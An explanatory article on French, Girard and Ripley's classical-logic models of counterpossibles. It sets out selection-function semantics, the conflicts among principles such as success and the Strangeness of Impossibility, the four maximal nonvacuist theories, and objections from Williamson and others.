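# French, Girard and Ripley's "Classical Counterpossibles": False Conditionals with Impossible Antecedents in Classical Logic

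## What is a counterpossible, and how can one be false if logic stays classical?

A counterfactual is a sentence about what would be so if something else were so, such as "if I had struck this match, it would have lit". Some counterfactuals have an antecedent (the "if" part) that could not have been true under any circumstances. Philosophers call these counterpossibles. Here is a pair of them:

- If someone created a square circle, we would be amazed.
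- If someone created a square circle, we would not be amazed.

The first sounds true and the second false. But on the account of counterfactuals that most philosophers start from, every counterpossible is true, including both of these. Vacuism is the view that this result is correct. Nonvacuism is the view that some counterpossibles are true and others false, and to defend it, many nonvacuists have posited worlds where the laws of logic fail. In *Classical Counterpossibles*, French, Girard and Ripley (2020) ask how much of nonvacuism one can have without such worlds. They take the square-circle pair from *A relevant theory of conditionals* by Mares and Fuhrmann (1995).

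People also reason seriously from impossible suppositions, often without knowing it. Nolan (1997), in *Impossible Worlds*, gives the example of set theory, where some mathematicians accept axioms that others reject. If mathematical truths are necessary, as Nolan thinks they are, then whichever side is wrong believes something that could not have been true. Both sides can still work out what would follow from the other's axioms. Suppose the axiom of foundation, which rules out sets that contain themselves, among other things, is true. If it were false, there would be a set of the kind it rules out, but 1 would still not equal 2. A theory on which everything follows from an impossible supposition implies that 1 would equal 2 as well.

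### Why the standard account makes both sentences true

A possible world is a complete way things could have been. A claim is possible if it is true at some possible world, and necessary if it is true at all of them. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis used possible worlds to state when a counterfactual is true. The sentence about the match is true if the match lights in the worlds where the speaker strikes it and which otherwise differ as little as possible from ours. Worlds where the speaker strikes it in a room without oxygen differ more from ours, so they don't make the sentence false. They would matter if the antecedent included the lack of oxygen.

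One way to write this is with a selection function, f, which takes a world w and a proposition A and returns the worlds most similar to w among those where A is true. "If A were the case, C would be the case" is true at w when C is true at every world in f(w, A). In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019), f always obeys a condition called success, which means that A is true at every world f returns.

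1. No possible world contains a square circle, so the set of worlds where someone creates one is empty.
2. By success, every world that f returns must belong to that set. So f returns nothing.
3. "We would be amazed" could fail only if we were not amazed at some selected world. There are no selected worlds, so the first sentence is true.
4. "We would not be amazed" could fail only if we were amazed at some selected world. There are still none, so the second sentence is true as well.

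Step 4 would work with any other consequent. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles*, compares the case to an office with no zebras in it, where it is trivially correct that all the zebras in the office are wearing pants. Lewis also had a formulation that ranks worlds by closeness. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, this formulation explicitly makes a counterfactual true if no accessible world makes its antecedent true. Lewis wrote that, faced with a supposition nobody can really entertain, one may shrug and reply, "If that were so, anything you like would be true!" Later vacuists, especially Timothy Williamson, have worked harder to explain why so many counterpossibles still seem false.

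The argument needs two assumptions to get an empty selection. Step 1 assumes that all worlds are possible, and step 2 assumes success. If we reject either assumption, the argument fails.

### Nolan's impossible worlds and the worry about logic

Nolan gives up the restriction to possible worlds. He proposes that for every proposition that cannot be true, there is an impossible world where it is true. The rest of the account stays much the same. A conditional is true if its consequent holds in the nearest worlds, possible or impossible, where its antecedent holds. His example is Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who tried to square the circle, which means using a ruler and compass to construct a square equal in area to a given circle. This is impossible, but there are impossible worlds where Hobbes does it in secret and as much as possible stays the same. Sick children in the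 mountains of South America do not care about it there, so it is true that they would not have cared if Hobbes had squared the circle. There is also an impossible world where every proposition is true, including that Hobbes squares the circle. That world is so unlike ours that it is not among the nearest, so "if Hobbes had squared the circle, everything would have been the case" is false.

Impossible worlds are hard to rank by similarity, and Nolan relies more on judgement than on any rule. He is tempted by one general constraint, the Strangeness of Impossibility Condition, under which any possible world is nearer to the actual world than any impossible world. This would keep impossible worlds from affecting everyday conditionals. For example, "If I had no legs, I could not walk" would be true even though in some impossible world I have no legs and walk anyway.

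If there is a world for every impossibility, then there is one where "A and B" is true and A is not, and nearly every other rule of inference also fails at some world. Defining a valid argument as one that preserves truth at all worlds would therefore weaken logic drastically, and Nolan reports the common worry that accepting impossible worlds means accepting non-classical logic. Some theories of counterpossibles do use non-classical logic. Mares (1997), in *Who's Afraid of Impossible Worlds?*, extends Lewis's account but replaces classical logic with LP, a logic in which a sentence can be both true and false. Mares and Fuhrmann build their theory on relevant logic, which rejects the classical rule that anything follows from a contradiction.

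Nolan does not share the worry. On his proposal, valid arguments only have to preserve truth at possible worlds, and impossible worlds affect only conditionals. *Williamson on Counterpossibles* (Berto, French, Priest and Ripley 2017) turns this idea into a formal system. At its impossible worlds, each sentence gets a truth value regardless of the values of its parts. A false counterpossible needs only two worlds, one possible and one impossible. Let A be a contradiction, let A be true and B false at the impossible world, and let supposing A at the possible world lead only to the impossible one. Then "if A were the case, B would be the case" is false at the possible world, where "and", "or" and "not" all behave classically.

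So accepting impossible worlds doesn't require abandoning classical logic, but Nolan can't use it freely inside a supposition. Classically, the claim that an electron in a distant galaxy both has and lacks negative charge entails everything, including that Nolan is a tap-dancing squid. Nolan denies that he would be a squid if there were such an electron. He therefore has to reject a principle that the Stalnaker and Lewis accounts both support: if B would be the case given A, and C follows logically from B, then C would be the case given A. He ends up expecting almost no distinctive principles to hold of conditionals regardless of their content. He thinks the nearest impossible worlds are mostly orderly, so ordinary reasoning about what would happen if someone proved π rational is usually fine. This seems right as a description of how people reason, but it doesn't help much in working out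 in advance which steps are safe.

### Models in which every world is classical

The phrase "impossible world" has more than one meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* begins with the idea of a way things could not have been, while other writers mean a world where the laws of logic fail. A world can be impossible in the first sense and still obey the laws of logic. For instance, many philosophers hold that water could not have been hydrogen peroxide, but supposing that it was doesn't violate the logic of "and", "or" and "not". French and colleagues build their models entirely from worlds where classical logic holds. Some of those worlds are still impossible, because they are not metaphysically possible relative to some other world.

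A model has these parts:

- **W**, a set of worlds, every one of which obeys classical logic.
- **R**, a function that takes a world x and returns the set R(x) of worlds that are metaphysically possible from x.
- **S**, a selection function that takes a world x and a proposition and returns a set of worlds, the ones to inspect when someone at x supposes that proposition.
- **A valuation**, which fixes the worlds at which each basic sentence p, q and so on is true.

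A proposition, here, is nothing more than a set of worlds. Write [φ] for the set of worlds in W where the sentence φ is true. The connectives "not", "and" and "or" work at each world exactly as they do in a first logic course. The remaining clauses are:

- ◇φ ("possibly φ") is true at x when φ is true at some world in R(x).
- Eφ ("conceivably φ") is true at x when φ is true at some world in W, whether or not that world is in R(x).
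- φ □→ ψ ("if φ were the case, ψ would be the case") is true at x when ψ is true at every world in S(x, [φ]). In symbols, S(x, [φ]) ⊆ [ψ].

Necessity, □φ, is true at x when φ is true at every world in R(x). The counterfactual keeps its familiar clause, with S in place of f. Unlike f, S can select worlds outside R(x), so an impossible antecedent no longer guarantees an empty selection.

Because propositions are sets of worlds, the wording of an antecedent makes no difference to S. If φ and χ are true at exactly the same worlds, then [φ] and [χ] are the same set, and supposing one amounts to supposing the other. Logically equivalent sentences, such as p and "not not p", are therefore interchangeable as antecedents. The system of Berto and colleagues gives every sentence its own relation between worlds, so it can distinguish antecedents that the classical models cannot.

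### A false counterpossible in two worlds

The smallest example has two worlds, x and y. Let R(x) = {x}, so only what is true at x is possible from x. Let p be true only at y, and let q be true at neither world. Let S(x, {y}) = {y}, so when someone at x supposes the proposition true only at y, the world to inspect is y. The rest of the example doesn't depend on R(y) or on the other values of S.

| Sentence | At x | Reason |
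|---|---|---|
| ◇p | false | x is the only world in R(x), and p is false there |
| Ep | true | p is true at y |
| p □→ p | true | the selected world is y, and p is true there |
| p □→ q | false | the selected world is y, and q is false there |
| p □→ ¬q | true | the selected world is y, and ¬q is true there |

So p is impossible at x but conceivable, and the counterpossible p □→ q is false at x, even though neither world contains a contradiction or a gap. If p is "Hobbes squared the circle" and q is "Hobbes ended world hunger", the last two rows match what most people would say about Hobbes. For the square-circle pair, let p be "someone creates a square circle" and add a sentence r, "we are amazed", that is true at y. Then p □→ r is true at x and p □→ ¬r is false.

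The model proves that two counterpossibles with the same antecedent can differ in truth value consistently with classical logic at every world. That is enough for a nonvacuist to answer the charge that the position requires a change of logic. The model does not prove that we would be amazed, since the two counterpossibles would have swapped truth values if r had been false at y.

At this stage S has no restrictions, not even success, and the same two worlds show how badly the resulting conditionals can behave. Since q is true nowhere, [q] is the empty set. If S(x, ∅) = {x}, then q □→ q is false at x, which means that q would not be the case even if q were the case. If S(x, {x}) = {y}, then ¬p □→ p is true at x, even though ¬p is also true there. Hardly anyone would want a theory of "if" to allow both results. French and colleagues deliberately start without restrictions so that each principle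 about counterfactuals has to be added as an explicit condition on S. They arrive at four theories by asking which of those conditions can hold together.

### What stays classical, and what the theory leaves out

The logic stays fully classical. Every sentence is either true or false at each world, never both, and excluded middle, "φ or not φ", always holds. So does explosion, the rule that anything follows from a contradiction, because no world makes a contradiction true. Explosion does not bring vacuism back, because it applies only to contradictory antecedents, and p in the example above is impossible but not contradictory.

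Classical logic also holds inside suppositions, where Nolan had to give it up. Suppose φ □→ ψ is true at x and χ follows from ψ. Then ψ is true at every world in S(x, [φ]). Those worlds obey classical logic, so χ is true at all of them too, and φ □→ χ is true at x. The argument works whether or not φ is possible. If Hobbes would have become rich by squaring the circle, and being rich entails owning more than five dollars, then he would have owned more than five dollars, however strange the nearest circle-squaring world is.

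A drawback of this approach is that French and colleagues have to set aside counterlogicals, the counterpossibles whose antecedents deny a law of logic. No contradiction is true at any world in their models, so all contradictions express the same proposition, the empty set, and every conditional with a contradictory antecedent is evaluated at the same worlds, those in S(x, ∅). If S(x, ∅) is empty, everything would be the case if it were both raining and not raining. If it contains a world, that world is classical, so no contradiction is true there, and it is false that if it were both raining and not raining, it would be both raining and not raining. Neither option captures how a classical logician works out what would hold if a rival logic were correct, which was the first use Nolan gave for impossible worlds. But nonvacuists disagree about counterlogicals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy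 lists several who think that these, unlike other counterpossibles, are all vacuous, and they won't mind the omission.

French and colleagues also offer no philosophical account of conceivability. They use "conceivable" as a convenient label for Eφ, which means that φ is true somewhere in the model, whether or not anyone can imagine it. So the formal theory cannot settle whether a square circle is conceivable. Someone who thinks the meaning of "circle" already excludes corners will leave every square-circle world out of W, and the antecedent of the opening pair will then express the empty set, just as a plain contradiction does. Someone who thinks corners are excluded by geometry rather than by the meanings of the words can include such worlds. This choice matters because in two of the four theories everything follows from an inconceivable supposition.

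## Which principles have to go, and which four theories remain?

Each principle about counterfactuals that French and colleagues consider amounts to a condition on the selection function S, and most belong to one of five families. In the table, X is the proposition [φ], the set of worlds where the antecedent φ is true. The arrow → is the "if" of elementary logic, which is false only when its left side is true and its right side is false.

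| Family | In words | Formula | Condition on S |
|---|---|---|---|
| id | Suppositions succeed: what you suppose is true under the supposition | φ □→ φ | S(x, X) ⊆ X |
| cp | Suppositions lead somewhere possible | (φ □→ ψ) → ◇ψ | S(x, X) contains a world in R(x) |
| ee | Suppositions are coherent | (φ □→ ψ) → Eψ | S(x, X) is not empty |
| nc | Necessary truths stay true under any supposition | □ψ → (φ □→ ψ) | S(x, X) ⊆ R(x) |
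| vac | Everything follows from an impossible supposition | ¬◇φ → (φ □→ ψ) | if X has no world in R(x), S(x, X) is empty |

Under the formula for ee, only conceivable things may follow from a supposition. This requires ee's condition, that S selects at least one world, because if S selects none, every consequent holds, including contradictions, which are inconceivable.

Each family also has weaker forms. The prefix c limits a principle to conceivable antecedents, and the prefix m limits it to possible ones. So cid is Eφ → (φ □→ φ), and mid is ◇φ → (φ □→ φ). Anything possible is conceivable, so id implies cid and cid implies mid, and the same goes for the other families. (The m-form of vac is empty, since no antecedent is both possible and impossible.)

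Three more principles stand outside the families:

- ecp: everything follows from an inconceivable supposition, ¬Eφ → (φ □→ ψ). This requires S(x, ∅) to be empty.
- mp, for modus ponens: if φ □→ ψ and φ are both true at a world, so is ψ. This requires S(x, X) to include x whenever x is in X.
- collapse: whatever is conceivable is possible, Eφ → ◇φ. This requires R(x) to be all of W.

French and colleagues require that a nonvacuist theory not imply cvac. Requiring only that it not imply vac would be too weak, because vac is the conjunction of ecp, which covers antecedents that are true nowhere, and cvac, which covers all other impossible antecedents. Suppose S(x, ∅) contains a world but S(x, X) is empty for every other impossible X. Then vac fails, because not everything follows from a contradiction, but everything still follows from Hobbes squaring the circle, if that is conceivable. A theory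 that implies collapse also fails the test, because if everything conceivable is possible, cvac has no cases to cover and holds trivially.

### Four conflicts

id conflicts with ee. Take a contradiction, such as "it is raining and not raining". It expresses the empty set. By id, S(x, ∅) must be a subset of the empty set, so it contains nothing. By ee, it must contain something.

ee conflicts with ecp for the same reason, since ecp directly requires S(x, ∅) to be empty. In fact id implies ecp, so anyone who accepts that all suppositions succeed also has to accept that everything follows from a contradiction.

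Both arguments rely on the assumption that no world makes a contradiction true. Huang and Wen (2026) drop this assumption in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*. Their models contain normal worlds, where classical logic holds, and "anti-logical" worlds, where a complex sentence can have any truth value regardless of its parts. In their stronger system, SCP1, every supposition succeeds and selects at least one world. When the antecedent is a contradiction, the selected worlds are anti-logical ones where the contradiction is true, so one can't rely on classical reasoning inside such a supposition. Huang and Wen keep classical reasoning for suppositions like "gold has atomic number 50", which they place among the normal worlds. But they class squaring the circle as a logical impossibility, so the supposition that Hobbes squared the circle selects anti-logical worlds.

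The other two conflicts concern antecedents that are conceivable, so the empty set plays no part in them. Here is why cid and ccp together imply collapse:

1. Let φ be conceivable.
2. By ccp, S(x, X) contains a world that is possible from x. Call it z.
3. By cid, φ is true at z.
4. So φ is true at a possible world, which means that φ is possible.

And here is why cid and cnc together imply cvac:

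1. Let φ be conceivable but impossible at x.
2. By cid, φ is true at every world in S(x, X).
3. By cnc, every world in S(x, X) is possible from x.
4. No possible world makes φ true, so S(x, X) is empty, and φ □→ ψ is true whatever ψ is.

The last argument can also be made without mentioning worlds. French (2024), in *Reflection*, derives vacuism in a formal logic from id, nc and the rule that lets one draw logical consequences inside a supposition. If φ is impossible, then "φ → ψ" is necessary for any ψ. By nc, "φ → ψ" would be true if φ were. By id, φ would be true too. ψ follows from these two, so ψ would also be true if φ were.

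Berto and colleagues object that Williamson begs the question by holding every necessary truth fixed under any supposition. But holding necessary truths fixed leads to vacuism only if success also holds. Someone could agree with Williamson about necessary truths and still accept that some counterpossibles are false, by denying that impossible suppositions succeed, as two of the four theories do.

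### The four theories

French and colleagues prove that the principles on their list allow exactly four maximal theories. A maximal theory avoids cvac, but adding any other principle from the list would make it imply cvac or become inconsistent. The table gives the strongest form of each principle that each theory can have. All four theories also include mp.

| Theory | Success | Coherence | Leads somewhere possible | Keeps necessary truths | ecp |
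|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful-Anti-Vacuism | cid | ee | mcp | mnc | no |
| Necessary-Anti-Vacuism | mid | ee | cp | nc | no |
| Necessary-Quasi-Vacuism | mid | cee | ccp | nc | yes |
| Successful-Quasi-Vacuism | id | cee | mcp | mnc | yes |

The anti-vacuist theories allow no vacuously true counterfactuals, and the quasi-vacuist theories allow them only for inconceivable antecedents. All four theories contain the same principles from the list for possible antecedents (mid, mee, mcp, mnc and mp) and differ only when the antecedent is impossible.

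A theory doesn't imply cvac if cvac fails in at least one model where the theory's principles hold. In every case, a model with two worlds, x and y, is enough. Let R(x) = {x} and R(y) = {y}, so that neither world is possible from the other. Let S work as follows at x, with x and y swapped throughout for its values at y.

| Theory | S(x, ∅) | S(x, {x}) | S(x, {y}) | S(x, {x, y}) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
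| Successful-Anti-Vacuism | {x} | {x} | {y} | {x} |
| Necessary-Anti-Vacuism | {x} | {x} | {x} | {x} |
| Necessary-Quasi-Vacuism | ∅ | {x} | {x} | {x} |
| Successful-Quasi-Vacuism | ∅ | {x} | {y} | {x} |

Take Successful-Quasi-Vacuism and check its principles at x:

- id holds because each selected set is a subset of the proposition supposed: ∅ of ∅, {x} of {x}, {y} of {y}, and {x} of {x, y}.
- ecp holds because S(x, ∅) is empty.
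- cee holds because the other three selections are not empty.
- mcp and mnc hold because the only propositions possible at x are {x} and {x, y}. Both select {x}, which is exactly R(x).
- mp holds because {x} and {x, y} are also the only propositions true at x, and x is among the worlds selected for each.

The same checks succeed at y by symmetry. Now let p be true only at y, and let q be true nowhere. At x, p is conceivable and impossible, but p □→ q is false, because the selected world is y and q is false there. So cvac fails in this model, and collapse fails too. The other three rows need the same kind of check.

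There is no fifth theory because two yes-or-no questions sort every acceptable set of principles from the list into one of the four. The first is whether the set includes at least one of id and cid. The second is whether it requires S(x, ∅) to be empty, which it does if it includes id or ecp.

Suppose the set includes id or cid. The last two conflicts then exclude cp, ccp, nc and cnc, which leaves mcp and mnc as the strongest options in their families. If the set requires S(x, ∅) to be empty, it can't include ee, and the remaining principles all belong to Successful-Quasi-Vacuism. If the set doesn't require this, it includes neither id nor ecp, and the remaining principles all belong to Successful-Anti-Vacuism.

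Suppose instead that the set includes neither id nor cid. If it includes ecp, it can't include ee, and it can't include cp either, because a selection that contains a possible world isn't empty. The remaining principles all belong to Necessary-Quasi-Vacuism. If the set doesn't include ecp, the remaining principles all belong to Necessary-Anti-Vacuism.

The four theories are maximal only relative to the list. Conditional excluded middle, which Stalnaker accepted and Lewis did not, is not on that list. This principle holds that for any φ and ψ, either φ □→ ψ or φ □→ ¬ψ. None of the four theories implies it, since S may select two worlds that disagree about ψ. But S never selects more than one world in the models above, so the principle is true in all of them. Adding it to any of the four theories therefore gives a stronger logic in which cvac still doesn't follow.

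### Which formula expresses the Strangeness of Impossibility

All four theories include mnc, ◇φ → (□ψ → (φ □→ ψ)). It requires S to select only possible worlds when φ is possible. This is Nolan's Strangeness of Impossibility, restated for selection functions.

Earlier writers had matched the condition with a different formula, (φ □→ ψ) → (◇φ → ◇ψ), which is equivalent to mcp. Berto and colleagues, who included French and Ripley, called it "easily checked" that the condition makes this formula valid. French, Girard and Ripley correct that claim in a footnote to *Classical Counterpossibles*. French later pointed out that Williamson had also matched the condition with this formula.

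Neither formula implies the other. Suppose x and z are both possible from x, φ is true only at z, and S(x, {z}) is empty. S selects no impossible world, so the Strangeness of Impossibility holds. But everything follows from φ at x, including contradictions, so something possible leads to something impossible and mcp fails. Conversely, let R(x) = {x} and S(x, {x, y}) = {x, y}. This selection contains a possible world, as mcp requires, but it also contains the impossible world y, so mnc fails. As French notes, in Nolan's setting mcp matches a weaker condition that Nolan called the *Lesser* Strangeness of Impossibility, on which no impossible world is closer than any possible one. This condition allows ties, so an impossible world can be selected alongside a possible one.

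The slip affects Berto and colleagues' argument that a nonvacuist can still define "necessarily φ" as "if φ were false, an absurdity would be true", where the absurdity is a sentence true at all and only the impossible worlds. In part of their proof, they infer that if the absurdity is true at every selected world, then no selected world is possible, so by the Strangeness of Impossibility φ is false at no possible world. This doesn't follow if no world is selected. The repair is easy, since mnc and mee together imply mcp and also close this gap. All four theories include mee, so the problem doesn't arise in them.

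Berto and colleagues count Nolan, Sara Bernstein and David Vander Laan among those who reject the Strangeness of Impossibility, and Mark Jago and Mares among those who accept it. They think it looks contentious as a claim about which worlds are most similar to ours, but natural if S is supposed to return worlds where the antecedent is true and other things are equal. If φ could have been true, then a world that is like ours except that φ is true should be possible. A philosopher who rejects the condition can still use the map, but will want a theory weaker than any of its four maximal ones.

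### Three impossible suppositions

The differences between the theories are easier to see with examples. Consider these antecedents:

- The liar sentence, "this sentence is not true", is both true and not true.
- The number 13 has 2 and 6 as factors.
- Water is an element.

The liar antecedent is a contradiction, so it is inconceivable in the technical sense. The table shows whether each theory counts "if that were so, it would be so" as true, assuming that W includes worlds where 13 has those factors and worlds where water is an element, but that none of them is possible from our world.

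| Theory | Liar | 13 | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful-Anti-Vacuism | false | true | true |
| Necessary-Anti-Vacuism | false | false | false |
| Necessary-Quasi-Vacuism | true, vacuously | false | false |
| Successful-Quasi-Vacuism | true, vacuously | true | true |

Necessary-Anti-Vacuism makes "if 13 had 2 and 6 as factors, it would have them" false. By ee, the supposition selects at least one world. By nc, every selected world is possible, and 13 doesn't have 2 and 6 as factors at any possible world. So the theory also implies that if 13 had 2 and 6 as factors, it would not have them. It likewise implies that if water were an element, it would still be a compound.

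Some of the verdicts depend on the assumption that these suppositions are conceivable. Someone who thinks the meanings of the number words exclude such factors will leave those worlds out of W, and the 13 column will then match the liar column. Successful-Anti-Vacuism would switch from true to false, and Necessary-Quasi-Vacuism from false to vacuously true. The verdict on Necessary-Anti-Vacuism is the same either way.

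In the two "Necessary" theories, when the antecedent is conceivable but impossible, necessary consequents always follow, by nc, and impossible ones never do, by ccp. If the axiom of foundation is a necessary truth, these theories correctly imply that 1 would still not equal 2 if the axiom were false. But they also imply that there would still be no set of the kind the axiom rules out, whereas Nolan's set theorists would infer that there is one. The theories are more flexible about contingent consequents. They can give the square-circle pair the truth values most people want, as long as the selected worlds are possible ones where we are amazed, even though nobody creates a square circle at any of them.

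The "Successful" theories give much better results for the set theorists and the chemistry, because S can select worlds where the supposition is true and some necessary truths are false. They differ when the supposition is a contradiction. On Successful-Anti-Vacuism, "if the liar sentence were both true and not true, it would be both true and not true" is false. On Successful-Quasi-Vacuism it is true, but only because every conditional with that antecedent is true, including "if the liar sentence were both true and not true, Hobbes would have squared the circle".

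French and colleagues leave the choice among the four to metaphysics. Only Successful-Quasi-Vacuism keeps both φ □→ φ and modus ponens without restriction, two principles that Berto and colleagues had called "obviously desirable". It is also essentially the logic that French adopted in 2024 to show how much of the vacuist's reasoning a nonvacuist can recover.

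## What objections does the approach face, and how have they been answered?

Few authors have responded directly to *Classical Counterpossibles*. French built on it in 2024. Kocurek and Jerzak cite it in two footnotes of *Counterlogicals as Counterconventionals*, and Huang and Wen cite it in one footnote, for its classification of logics. None tries to refute it. The main objections come from the wider dispute between vacuists and nonvacuists, and several predate the paper. They apply a little differently to models in which every world is classical.

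### Impossible worlds under another name

Someone who distrusts impossible worlds may suspect that French and colleagues still use them under another name. They do use impossible worlds, but openly. Kocurek and Jerzak describe the impossible worlds in these models as "logically consistent and maximal", where maximal means that every sentence or its negation is true.

Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno had already said, in *Remarks on Counterpossibles* (2013), that nonvacuists need not abandon classical logic. But Kocurek and Jerzak list them among the philosophers who deny that all counterlogicals are vacuous, and classical logic can't hold at a world where a contradiction is true. So Brogaard and Salerno's claim is closer to Nolan's view that classical logic holds at possible worlds and may fail elsewhere. French and colleagues, by contrast, keep classical logic at every world in the model.

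In the two "Necessary" theories, S never selects an impossible world, because necessary truths stay true under every supposition. Impossible worlds are used only to distinguish antecedents. Without them, "someone creates a square circle" and "water is an element" would both express the empty set, so supposing one would amount to supposing the other. Necessary-Anti-Vacuism even allows a false counterpossible in a model with no impossible worlds. If every world is possible from every other and S(x, ∅) = {x}, then nothing false at x follows from a contradiction. But every impossible supposition in such a model has the same consequences, which is why French and colleagues ask for more.

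Vacuists may need impossible worlds for other purposes. Timothy Williamson thinks we can learn that something is necessary by supposing its negation and developing the supposition until we reach a contradiction. He therefore accepts that people can suppose impossibilities. Berto and colleagues argue that a natural account of such thoughts uses impossible worlds. Their argument is suggestive at most, since describing people's thoughts may require different tools from explaining what makes a counterfactual true.

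### Is the logic too weak?

In *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), Williamson warned that nonvacuists might have to reject elementary principles of the logic of counterfactuals. Berto and colleagues took him to have two principles in mind. One is that φ □→ φ is always true. The other is closure, the principle that whatever follows logically from things that would be the case given φ would also be the case given φ. In classical logic, any contradiction entails any other, so the two principles imply that if 2 were both equal and not equal to 3, it would be raining and not raining. Berto and colleagues found this unacceptable and gave up closure for impossible antecedents.

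French replied to the objection by comparing two logics. The vacuist logic, Vac, adds four principles to a basic modal logic:

- φ □→ φ.
- □ψ → (φ □→ ψ), so necessary truths stay true under any supposition.
- Closure.
- Equivalence: logically equivalent antecedents have the same consequences.

The nonvacuist logic, NVac, keeps φ □→ φ unchanged and limits the other three to cases where φ is possible. The limited form of the principle about necessary truths is mnc, the Strangeness of Impossibility.

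French then translates the vacuist's sentences into ones that a nonvacuist can accept. The translation replaces each A □→ B with ◇A → (A □→ B) and leaves everything else the same. For example, a vacuist holds that if Sally squared the circle, we would not be surprised. A nonvacuist thinks this is false, but can agree that either it is impossible for Sally to square the circle, or we would not be surprised if she did.

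The result is that Vac proves a formula exactly when NVac proves its translation. The proof has two halves:

1. Suppose Vac proves a formula. Each step of its proof has a counterpart in NVac. For instance, □ψ → (φ □→ ψ) becomes □ψ → (◇φ → (φ □→ ψ)), which is mnc with its conditions in a different order, and each use of closure becomes a use of the limited form.
2. Suppose NVac proves the translation of a formula. Every principle of NVac is either a principle of Vac or a weaker version of one, so Vac proves the translation too. In Vac, A □→ B and its translation are equivalent, because they could differ only when A is impossible, and then Vac makes both true. So Vac also proves the original formula.

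A nonvacuist can therefore use any inference the vacuist can, after adding the premise that the antecedents are possible. In French's example, "if kangaroos did not have tails, they would fall over", that premise is uncontroversial. It is harder to justify when we don't know whether the antecedent is possible, as with the axioms that set theorists dispute.

In the four theories of French and colleagues, closure holds without such a premise because every selected world obeys classical logic. Equivalence also holds without restriction. In this respect NVac is weaker than Successful-Quasi-Vacuism, although French calls the two "essentially" the same. The translation result still holds if one adds full closure to NVac, because the larger logic proves nothing that Vac doesn't.

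The drawback of closure is that explicit contradictions either imply everything (in the quasi-vacuist theories) or fail to imply themselves (in the anti-vacuist ones).

Closure also makes it harder to answer another of Williamson's arguments, about proofs by reductio. To prove that there is no largest prime, we suppose that there is one, p, and consider p! + 1, which is one more than the product of all the numbers from 1 to p. If p were the largest prime, p! + 1 would be prime, because no number from 2 to p divides it, but also composite, because it is larger than p, which is absurd. Williamson doubts that a nonvacuist is entitled to these counterfactuals, since the numbers might behave very differently if there were a largest prime. Berto and colleagues reply that the counterfactual wording may just express what follows from an assumption, or that the counterfactuals may be literally true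 because we hold ordinary arithmetic fixed during a proof.

The second reply is harder to make in classical models. If "composite" means "not prime", as it does for numbers above 1, then "p! + 1 would be prime" and "p! + 1 would be composite" can both be true only if S selects no worlds. The anti-vacuist theories never allow this, so their defenders have to say that the counterfactual wording isn't literal. The quasi-vacuist theories allow it only for inconceivable antecedents. Their defenders could say that worlds with a largest prime are excluded from W during a proof, but then everything else follows from the supposition too.

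Williamson also objects that nonvacuists can't freely substitute one name for another name of the same thing. For example, they can't automatically infer from "If the rocket had continued on its course, it would have hit Hesperus" and "Hesperus is Phosphorus" that it would have hit Phosphorus. Berto and colleagues reject the general rule but recover this inference by adding the premise that the rocket could have continued on its course. The same repair works in all four theories. By mnc, a possible supposition selects only possible worlds, and if Hesperus is necessarily Phosphorus, the rocket hits both or neither at each of those worlds. In the "Necessary" theories, the inference is valid even when the supposition is impossible, but this has the unwelcome consequence that if Hesperus had not been Phosphorus, it would still have been Phosphorus.

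### Contradictions and rival logics

A different complaint is that classical models are too coarse. Kocurek and Jerzak give examples like these:

- If France both were and weren't a monarchy, its revolutionaries would be bewildered.
- If the liar sentence were true and also untrue, the moon would consist of green cheese.

The first seems true and the second false. But both antecedents express the empty set, so the truth of both conditionals depends on S(x, ∅). A quasi-vacuist has to accept the one about the moon. An anti-vacuist can reject it, but if they accept that a contradictory France would bewilder the revolutionaries, they must also accept that a contradictory liar sentence would.

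Another objection concerns judgements about a single contradiction. According to Berto and colleagues, "if it were raining and not raining, it would be raining" and "if it were raining and not raining, it would not be raining" both appear true. With the consequents "it would be Tuesday" and "it would not be Tuesday" instead, both sentences appear false. None of the four theories can fit all of these judgements. If S(x, ∅) is empty, both sentences about Tuesday are true. If S(x, ∅) contains a world, it is either raining or not raining at that world, so one of the sentences about rain is false.

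French and colleagues sketch a way around the problem that uses many logical universes instead of one. A natural way to fill in the sketch is to give each universe its own logic. W would be the classical universe, and supposing that a rival logic is correct would lead to worlds in a different one. Closure would then hold only relative to the logic of the universe a supposition leads to.

Huang and Wen have worked out a system with three layers of worlds, in which a supposition leads no further out than it has to:

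| Supposition | Where it leads | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| I missed the bus | Metaphysically possible worlds | Classical logic and all metaphysically necessary truths |
| Water is XYZ (an imaginary compound) | Other worlds where classical logic holds | Classical logic |
| A contradiction | Anti-logical worlds | Only the supposition itself |

At an anti-logical world, "A" can be true while "A or B" is false. In Huang and Wen's basic system, SCP, a supposition can select no worlds, so everything can still follow from an impossible supposition. SCP1 rules this out. Huang and Wen prove that every valid formula in each system follows from that system's axioms, and that a mechanical procedure can check whether a formula is valid. For suppositions that are true at some classical world, SCP1 is close to the "Successful" theories. It differs from them on contradictions, where closure fails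 in SCP1, as it does in the account by Berto and colleagues.

Huang and Wen apply the selection function to sentences instead of sets of worlds so that two contradictions can have different consequences. But neither system requires logically equivalent sentences to select the same worlds, even when the sentences are possible. So "if it were raining" and "if it were not the case that it was not raining" could have different consequences. The systems also lack modus ponens for counterfactuals. One could add conditions to fix both problems, and would want to for everyday reasoning.

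Kocurek and Jerzak think that counterlogicals shouldn't be analysed using worlds where logic fails. One example is "if intuitionistic logic were right, the continuum hypothesis would either be true or not be true". This can seem false, because intuitionistic logic doesn't include excluded middle and the usual axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis. But we describe counterfactual situations in our own language. If people had used "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" for different objects, Hesperus would still have been Phosphorus. In the same way, if "or" and "not" obey excluded middle as we use them, the sentence about the continuum hypothesis is true, and we can hear it as false only by changing what those words mean.

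Such changes in meaning are common outside logic. "If Pluto were a planet, Ceres and Eris would be planets too" is false if we imagine Pluto with a different orbit, but true if we keep its orbit and loosen the definition of "planet". Kocurek and Jerzak therefore evaluate each sentence at a world together with a convention, which fixes the meanings of the basic sentences and of words like "and" and "not". The selection function returns pairs of a world and a convention. A contradiction can be true under a convention where "not" has a nonclassical meaning, and different contradictions can select different pairs. If a speaker insists on the classical meanings, no pair makes a contradiction true and, given success, everything follows from it.

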